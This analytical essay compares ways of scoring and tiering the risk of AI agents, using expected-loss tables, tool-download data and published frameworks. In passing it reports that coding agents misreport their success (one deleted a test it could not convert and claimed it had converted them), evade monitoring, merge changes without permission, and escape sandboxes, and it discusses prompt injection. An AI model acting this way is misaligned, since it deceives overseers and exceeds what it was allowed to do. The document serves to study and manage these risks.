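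Developers reduced the possible damage in other ways too. Some agents could only read a live system and write bug reports for engineers. Teams often released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less harm and experts were nearby. Systems that served outside customers had particularly tight workflows. Pan and colleagues collected their data in 2025, partly through their own professional networks, so the percentages may not describe agents in general or agents in late 2026. But the interviews, unlike usage statistics alone, explain why freedom and low stakes so often go together.

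An invented example shows how much this can distort a comparison. A company has 1,000 minor tasks, where an error costs $10, and 1,000 major ones, where an error costs $1,000. A restricted agent makes an error in 1% of tasks and a free one in 3%, on both kinds of task. Its managers are cautious, so they use the free agent for 900 of the minor tasks but only 100 of the major ones.

| Agent | Task | Number of tasks | Errors | Total loss |
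|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Minor | 900 | 27 | $270 |
| Free | Major | 100 | 3 | $3,000 |
| Restricted | Minor | 100 | 1 | $10 |
| Restricted | Major | 900 | 9 | $9,000 |

The free agent triples the expected loss on any given task, even though its average loss per task is lower, at $3.27 compared with $9.01 for the restricted agent. If the managers relied on these averages and used the free agent for everything, the company's total loss would rise from $12,280 to $30,300.

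Comparing only tasks with similar stakes would remove the distortion in this example, but in real data, people who grant more freedom may also differ in other ways. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Each prompt led to about five actions by the agent when Claude rated the user a novice at the task, and 12 when it rated the user an expert. Sessions ended in success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time for novices and 28% to 33% of the time for users rated intermediate or higher. A simple comparison of long and short runs would therefore partly compare experts with novices, and could make long runs look better than they are.

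The same study measured something closer to control over the next step. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. When the agent made most of the planning decisions, it took more actions per turn, about 16. Researchers could use this measure to compare sessions with similar stakes, but the study didn't record harm.

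The distortion works the other way if developers give the freest agents the widest permissions.

### What the tools can do

Merlin Stein's *How are AI agents used?* shows that agents' tools are becoming more powerful. Stein classified 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. About 36% were action tools, which can change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending money. The others only read or analyze information. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

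Downloads count installations, not tool calls, and Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 packages that contained the tools. The figures also count each installation as one use of every tool in the package. They are probably a better measure of what developers were trying out than of what agents do every day.

General-purpose tools, such as those that operate a web browser or run any code, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of these downloads involved tools that can act. A single browser tool can let an agent read pages that strangers have written and also fill in forms and press buttons, and security researchers care about both abilities. Untrusted input and wide permissions may therefore often occur together in practice, which would make their effects harder to separate.

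Most action tools support work with moderate stakes, such as administering computer systems. Finance is an exception, with more tools than expected given its high stakes. The number of packages that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. In medicine, by contrast, Stein found tools that process images but none that authorize prescriptions. Companies may keep riskier tools private.

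Agents have also been working alone for longer. According to Anthropic, the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from less than 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, although the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. Autonomy and reach have grown over roughly the same period, but this is weak evidence of a link between them, because almost everything about a technology grows when it is spreading quickly.

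### Closer to counting harm

A better test would count what went wrong instead of asking a model what might go wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and from Transluce, the research organization that published the study. Around 2% of the sessions contained a severe case of an agent exaggerating its success, and around 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. Others added changes to the main version of a program without permission.

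Agents really did these things, but their actions didn't necessarily cause harm. Deleting a test hurts nobody if a colleague notices before the software reaches customers. The sessions also come only from coding agents, so they can't show how a fixed pipeline would have done on the same work.

Anthropic came closer to counting harm when it compared flagged Claude Code sessions under manual approval with those in auto mode. A model rated the worst outcomes from 0 to 10, where 0 meant a local change the user could fully reverse, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. A second scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At every level of severity, harm that users hadn't asked for was more common with manual approval than in auto mode. We would expect the opposite if harm simply rose as people approved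 fewer actions, though a classifier still checks the agent in auto mode.

Users in that comparison had chosen their own mode. A fairer comparison became possible on 14 August 2026, when auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans but not, for the time being, on the Enterprise plan for businesses. Many users now have auto mode without having chosen it. Researchers could measure how the rate of harm changed for those users and subtract any change among Enterprise customers over the same weeks. This would still test the effect of who approves actions, not of who picks the next step.

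### An experiment that could settle it

To separate the model's freedom from everything that usually comes with it, researchers would have to assign both at random. They could build a simulated company, give the same model the same tasks and vary four things independently:

| What varies | Safer setting | Riskier setting (or freer, for the first row) |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | Code fixes the steps | The model picks each step in a loop |
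| Permissions | Small payments to known suppliers only | Payments of any size to anyone |
| Reversibility | Payments wait 24 hours, and a simulated clerk can cancel them | Payments are immediate and final |
| Untrusted input | Bills come only from suppliers the company has checked | Strangers can also send bills, some with attacks |

Two settings for each of four factors make 2⁴ = 16 versions of the system. The researchers would run every version many times and measure money lost, private records leaked and files destroyed separately, because freedom might affect one type of harm and not another. They would also count completed tasks, because a system could avoid causing harm by doing nothing.

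Each position predicts a different pattern. If risk rises with autonomy, free loops should cause more harm than fixed steps in most versions, even those with narrow permissions and trusted input. If risk lies in tools and input, changing those should make a large difference and changing the orchestration a small one. If describing risk requires several dimensions together, each factor's effect should depend heavily on the others. For instance, a free loop might be harmless when payments are small and reversible but very costly when they are large and final.

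The experiment would need many runs, because serious harm is rare. Suppose 2% of runs with fixed steps end in harm and 3% of runs with a free loop do. The researchers would need about 3,800 runs of each kind, or 7,600 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The same 7,600 runs could also test the other three factors, because every run has a setting for each. Testing whether the effect of freedom depends on another factor would take about four times as many runs, or roughly 30,000, to detect a difference of the same size. These estimates would be too low if the researchers repeated the same few tasks, so they would need a wide range of tasks.

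The tasks would have to be ones a fixed pipeline can do, such as paying bills, issuing refunds or sorting requests, so the result might not apply to open-ended research or programming, where nobody could write the steps beforehand. The researchers should test several models, because fixing the order of steps helped older models much more than the newest ones in the prompt injection experiments. Attackers should be able to adapt to each version, and some runs should have no attacker, so the study also counts ordinary mistakes. The rules for human approval should stay the same throughout or vary at random as a fifth factor.

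Even a good experiment couldn't show how often each combination occurs in real companies. For that, researchers would need usage data with records of what happened afterwards, such as refunds, restored backups and incident reports. AI developers hold most of the usage data, but outsiders are starting to get some access. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies and did the analysis, while the company collected the data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for independent evaluators to report incidents, with about as much access as the company's own risk teams. Their reports would cover agents at one AI company, but the riskiest combinations may be in its customers' finance or medical systems.

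## How several dimensions are combined into one risk tier

Few organizations can wait for such an experiment before deciding whether a system may run and who has to approve it. Many sort their systems into risk tiers, each with its own safeguards. If risk has several dimensions, they have to combine the scores for each dimension into one tier, and how they combine them can affect the tier as much as the scores do.

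Suppose an assessor scores two systems from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on how independently they work and how much damage their tools can do. System A scores 3 for independence and 1 for damage, and system B scores 2 for both.

| Method | System A | System B | Riskier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| Multiply them | 3 | 4 | B |
| Take the worst score | 3 | 2 | A |
| Compare each dimension | 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 | No answer |

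One method is a partial order, in which one system counts as safer than another only if it is no worse on any dimension. Another method, the bundled ladder, needs no arithmetic because it describes each tier as a package of features, but it works only for systems whose features match one of those packages.

### An expected loss for comparison

We can compare the methods against an estimate of what each system might cost in a year. All the figures here are invented.

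| | Invoice pipeline | Coding agent in its sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 10,000 invoices | 10,000 runs |
| Dangerous cases | 1 in 1,000 is hostile, so 10 | 1% attempt something harmful, so 100 |
| Cases that get through | 5% of attacks succeed, so 0.5 | The sandbox fails in 1 of 10,000 attempts, so 0.01 |
| Damage per case | 20,000 euros | 100,000 euros |
| Share recovered | 30% | None |
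| Expected loss per year | 7,000 euros | 1,000 euros |

The pipeline is seven times as costly as the coding agent, although the pipeline is at the bottom of the ladder and the coding agent is near the top. The coding agent becomes the more costly of the two if the sandbox fails in more than 0.07% of attempts, because at that rate its cost equals the pipeline's: 100 × 0.0007 × 100,000 = 7,000 euros.

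That threshold is hard to check. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.07%, the company would need to see about 4,300 harmful attempts without a failure. At 100 attempts a year, this would take 43 years of ordinary use, so the company would have to provoke the attempts in tests. Even then, the attempts might not be independent, because a model that finds one hole can use it again. Given how models got out of their test environments in 2026, the company shouldn't simply assume a rate of 1 in 10,000.

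Suppose the company gives the payment tool to an agent that works in a loop, and 15% of attacks succeed instead of 5%. The expected loss is 10 × 0.15 × 20,000 × 0.7 = 21,000 euros, three times the pipeline's. The agent's rung multiplies the risk from the tool, but the multiplier would be smaller if more attacks already succeeded against the pipeline.

An average also doesn't show how often losses happen or how large each one is. The pipeline would lose money about once every two years, while the coding agent would cause one large loss a century. A small company that couldn't survive losing 100,000 euros might reasonably worry more about the agent.

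### AWS's bundled ladder

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which Amazon Web Services published in November 2025, sorts systems into four scopes. Its running example is a system that arranges meetings.

| Scope | Who starts it | What it may change | Meeting example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: No agency | A person | Nothing, and it follows fixed steps | Suggests times |
| 2: Prescribed agency | A person | Only what a person approves | Suggests a time and sends the invitation once the user agrees |
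| 3: Supervised agency | A person | Connected systems, without approval, planning its own steps | Books the best time |
| 4: Full agency | The system itself | Several systems, without approval | Finds an agreed meeting in some notes and books it |

AWS distinguishes agency (what a system may do) from autonomy (how far it acts without people). It says a system can have a lot of one and little of the other. But in its matrix the two always rise together, from none to limited, high and full, so no scope fits a system with high agency and low autonomy. The meeting example also shows that the scopes depend little on control flow. In every scope, the system looks up calendars and picks a time. The scopes differ mainly in whether the system can book the meeting, whether someone approves the booking and who starts the process.

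A fixed pipeline that changes outside systems doesn't fit any of the scopes. The invoice pipeline follows predetermined steps, as in Scope 1, but Scope 1 systems are read-only. Scope 2 requires approval, and the pipeline runs without it. Scope 3 systems also make changes without approval, but they plan, and the pipeline doesn't. The pipeline also starts by itself when an email arrives, and Scope 4 includes systems that start under predefined conditions.

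The pipeline should go in Scope 3 or 4, because the risk to the company's money depends more on what the pipeline can do without approval than on how it orders its steps. It wouldn't need some of the safeguards for those scopes, such as stopping an agent from expanding its own abilities, but putting it in Scope 1 would be a worse mistake. One of AWS's main concerns for Scope 1 is prompt injection that breaks the predetermined flow, and a data-flow attack on the account number leaves that flow intact. According to AWS's shorter overview, *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, Scope 4 "brings the most risk", so a company that put its pipeline in Scope 1 would probably also give it the least attention.

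### Adding scores

AIVSS, OWASP's system for scoring security flaws in agents, adds up scores for ten factors, such as autonomy, tools, memory and the agent's ability to modify itself. An assessor scores each factor 0, 0.5 or 1, and the total determines how much to raise the flaw's CVSS score, a standard rating of software flaws from 0 to 10.

In one example, an attacker's message makes a chain of agents fail. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.1, and the factors add up to 8 out of 10. The multiplier is 0.97 because someone has shown how to exploit the flaw. The result is 7.1 + (10 − 7.1) × 0.8 × 0.97, or about 9.4.

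Since all ten factors have equal weight, long-term memory raises the score as much as broad access to powerful tools. OWASP warns against averaging the final scores, because the step from 5 to 6 may not mean the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. The same objection applies to adding the ten factors. Strong safeguards can lower the result by at most 33%, even though a low cap on payments can prevent far more than 33% of the loss. OWASP describes the 33% limit as provisional until organizations report how well their safeguards work.

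Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, combine a product with a sum in a score for banks and other financial institutions:

*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

*I* is the greatest harm a wrong output could do, from 1 to 10. *A* is autonomy, from 1 if a person approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. It measures human oversight, so a fixed pipeline and a free loop can get the same value. *T* adds up the tools, which have these weights:

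- 0.5 for reading internal data
- 1.0 for reading from an outside service
- 2.5 for writing something that people can reverse
- 5.0 for writing something irreversible, such as a wire transfer

*T* can't exceed 20, so the highest possible score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in the top tier, those that score at least 15.2 but less than 28.5 are in the middle tier, and the rest are in the bottom tier.

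The cap stops a long tool list from inflating the score, as it would in a simple sum. One of the paper's simulated agents searches company documents with 60 read-only tools, has an impact of 2 and needs approval for everything. Simply adding a term for its tools to the product of impact and autonomy would give 2 + 30 = 32, close to the score of an agent that trades without supervision. With the cap and the weights, it scores 9.2 and stays in the bottom tier.

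The cap also limits the effect of dangerous tools, because four irreversible ones reach it. If every action needs approval, an agent with maximum impact and any number of irreversible tools scores at most 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, so it is always in the bottom tier. Agents in that tier need only basic checks of their outputs, while top-tier agents must also pass prompt injection tests. The scoring therefore relies heavily on the person who approves the actions, but most testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts let a dangerous command through.

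### Multiplying scores

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calculates system risk as criticality × autonomy × permission × impact. Criticality is what would break if the system failed, and impact is how far the damage would spread. Multiplying makes sense in principle, because expected loss is the likelihood of a loss times its size.

But a score from 1 to 3 isn't a probability. If the coding agent's sandbox failed in 1 of 100 attempts instead of 1 of 10,000, the expected loss would rise a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000 euros, while raising a score from 1 to 3 would only triple the result. Multiplying also counts the same thing twice if two factors overlap, as criticality and impact may.

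Security specialist Ken Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, proposes a simpler product to fix AWS's ladder. Huang objects that the ladder mixes up what a system can read or write with how independently it acts. The proposed grid separates them:

| | Low independence (1) | Medium (2) | High (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Write only (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
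| Read and write (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Unlike AWS's ladder, the grid has a place for an agent that acts independently but can only read. Huang's example is a fraud-detection agent that continuously searches payment records and can only report what it finds. It scores 3, while an agent that can write, but only with approval each time, scores 2. Yet Huang argues that the fraud agent is inherently less risky, because a hijacked agent with write access could still get a malicious change approved. If Huang is right, the multiplication ranks the two agents in the wrong order.

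### Taking the worst score

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) bases an agent's risk tier on its worst score, because an average can hide one serious danger among many harmless features. An assessor rates the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, action authority, reversibility and data sensitivity, and a single 3 puts it in the high tier. An agent at the observer level, the top of Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale, also goes in the high tier.

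ARC also uses an average of 1.5 as a boundary between the low and medium tiers, but this has no effect. An average can reach 1.5 only if some dimension scores at least 2, and a single score of 2 already puts the agent in the medium tier.

This rule barely distinguishes among the systems that need the most attention. Twelve dimensions with three scores each allow 3¹² = 531,441 different profiles. One is low, 4,095 are medium, and the other 527,345 (99.2%) are high. Real systems aren't spread evenly over the possible profiles, but four of the seven types that Liu and colleagues score as illustrations are high and none is low. A company with fifty high-tier agents would need another method to decide which to examine first.

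One wrong score can also change the tier. In the illustrations, systems that execute payments and purchases are rated medium, while systems that only advise people are rated high because some of them read regulated data. The payment systems get a 1 for action authority, which the rubric reserves for read-only or advisory systems. "Full transaction execution authority" should get a 3, and that correction alone would move them to the high tier. Liu and colleagues do say that medium is arguably the lowest acceptable tier for a customer-facing payment agent, and accept that different users may score the same system differently.

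### Leaving the dimensions separate

Singapore's government lists the dimensions but leaves the weighing to each organization. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes risk as a function of likelihood and impact. Its risk factors include all four facts that the frameworks discussed earlier covered only in part:

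- **Control flow** affects likelihood. An agent that defines its whole workflow is less predictable than one that follows a set procedure.
- **Untrusted input** affects likelihood, because an agent exposed to outside systems is easier to attack.
- **Tool permissions** affect impact, through whether the agent can write and how many actions it can take.
- **Reversibility** affects impact. An agent can easily reschedule a meeting, but it can't take back an email to an outsider.

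IMDA treats control flow as a factor in the likelihood of harm, which is consistent with NVIDIA's view of an agent's autonomy level as a risk multiplier. Both favor access controls over instructions in a prompt, and IMDA notes that a fixed workflow may suit some tasks better than an agent.

Without weights, the list supports only a partial order. The coding agent is worse than the invoice pipeline on control flow and task complexity but better on reversibility and exposure to outsiders, so neither ranks as safer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles leave some pairs unranked for the same reason.

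A partial order is more useful for judging a change to one system. Holding payments for 24 hours improves the pipeline's reversibility and makes no other factor worse, so the company can call it an improvement without agreeing on weights. The company would need weights to judge whether replacing the pipeline with a free-running agent that can pay only known suppliers is an improvement, because control flow gets worse while permissions get better.

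Companies have devised their own ways to combine the dimensions. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, scores each type of IT request by how bad an error would be, whether people could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. An agent handles the lowest tier, about 60% of requests, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. The drug company MSD instead assigns each of its agents to one of five levels of agency, which combine permissions, oversight and data access much as AWS's scopes do.

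Assigning tiers to individual actions is more precise than assigning them to whole systems, since one agent can both answer a question and change a password. But Dayos treats everything in its lowest tier as fully reversible, including password resets and access requests, even though these could expose data to an impostor.

ExxonMobil separates what an agent can do from what it may do. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, give each system a capability level from C1 to C5 and an allowed autonomy level from A1 to A5. The capability level sets the maximum autonomy level, so a C3 system can't run above A3. Reviewers start at that maximum and lower the allowed level until they consider the risk acceptable. If the risk is still unacceptable at A1, where a person calls the agent for one small task at a time, the company has to redesign the system.

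The paper describes two systems in use. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan the whole job (C4) but runs under supervision (A3), because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act under supervision (C3), but it only gives advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

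This avoids assuming that a capable model is dangerous in itself, or that a permitted one is capable. It doesn't include a method for weighing the dimensions, though, because decisions about acceptable risk rely on ExxonMobil's existing questionnaires.

The framework would probably bar the invoice pipeline in its present form. The pipeline's model only extracts values when called, which suggests C1 and therefore a ceiling of A1, where the system can't start by itself. The coding agent could run at A3, because Zheng and colleagues count code changes under version control as reversible. These results are the opposite of what the ladder suggests. However, the ceiling doesn't account for who can write the input, so it would also bar a simple system that reliably pays bills from a trusted list.

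### The two systems under the schemes

The score from Narayanan and Nagaraj puts the invoice pipeline in the top tier. Unsupervised payments are closest to their examples of an impact of 10. *A* is 5 because nobody reviews the payments. Reading the mailbox (0.5) and making a transfer (5.0) give a *T* of 5.5. The total is 0.6 × (10 × 5) + 0.4 × 5.5 = 32.2.

The coding agent proposes changes for a person to accept, which fits an impact of 5, and nobody reviews its individual steps. Reading files (0.5), editing them (2.5) and running tests (2.5) also add up to 5.5. Its total is 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 17.2, which puts it in the middle tier.

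The tools contribute the same amount to both scores, even though one system moves money and the other edits a disposable copy. The whole difference comes from the impact score, which depends on judgment. An assessor who counted a possible sandbox escape as the greatest harm could also give the coding agent a 10, and the two systems would tie.

Under ARC, the pipeline scores 3 for autonomy, action authority and access to outside systems, so it is in the high tier. The coding agent scores no higher than 2 if the assessor decides that the developer can step in during a run. If the assessor gives it a 3 for autonomy because nobody watches in real time, it is also in the high tier.

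The table adds the agent that makes payments in a loop, assuming it has the same two tools as the pipeline.

| Method | Invoice pipeline | Coding agent | Payment agent in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss (invented) | 7,000 euros | 1,000 euros | 21,000 euros |
| Control-flow ladder | Bottom | Near the top | Near the top |
| AWS | Scope 1, 3 or 4 | Scope 3 | Scope 4 |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | 32.2, top tier | 17.2, middle tier | 32.2, top tier |
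| Huang | 6 or 9 | 9 | 9 |
| ARC | High | Medium or high | High |

Narayanan and Nagaraj's score and ARC both rank the pipeline at or above the coding agent, in line with the expected losses. AWS's matrix can rank either one first. Huang's product can't rank the pipeline first, because the coding agent already has the maximum score. The pipeline ties with the coding agent if it counts as both reading and writing, and ranks lower if it counts as only writing. The product has no factor for a sandbox.

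None of the four schemes separates the pipeline from the looping payment agent as the expected losses do. The AWS scheme can put them in different scopes, but only if its criteria are applied leniently to the pipeline's unsupervised payments. The other three measure autonomy by human oversight, which is the same for both, so they don't account for the loop's effect on how often attacks succeed.

Making payments reversible also lowers these scores only slightly. If a 24-hour hold raised the share of stolen money recovered from 30% to 90%, the pipeline's expected loss would fall from 7,000 to 1,000 euros. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula, the transfer's weight would drop from 5.0 to 2.5, which would lower the total by one point, to 31.2. The pipeline would stay in the top tier unless the assessor also lowered its impact score.

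### Tests against incidents

None of these schemes comes with a test of whether systems in higher tiers cause more harm. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 agents, but they tested how one agent's failure affects others and whether software can detect changes in an agent's reasoning. ARC's scores are illustrative, and Zheng and colleagues leave a wider evaluation to future work. The companies in IMDA's framework describe how they assign tiers but don't report how much harm occurred in each tier.

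Incidents have influenced which dimensions researchers choose. For *agent-risk* (2026), two language models compared 30 reported incidents and 23 earlier taxonomies, surveys and frameworks with a list of 20 candidate characteristics. This comparison leaves out systems that ran without trouble.

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) comes closer to a real test by comparing predicted severity with the recorded costs of 87 AI incidents. It reports a rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean the two orders match exactly. The predictions rank threats, such as particular kinds of attack, rather than the systems an organization might deploy, but researchers could check agent tiers against costs in the same way.

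Public incident records alone wouldn't be enough. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that its counts can't be used to estimate how common failures are or how well safeguards work, because the counts depend on who publishes, and people rarely report safeguards that worked. The registry also gives each attack one record, whether it had one victim or thousands.

Companies could fill part of this gap with their own data, because they know how many times each system ran. Dayos already audits a sample of its fully automated requests every two weeks, so it could count errors per thousand requests. But comparing tiers would still be difficult, because systems in a high tier get stronger safeguards. If those systems caused few losses, the company would have to work out whether the tier was too high or the safeguards had worked.
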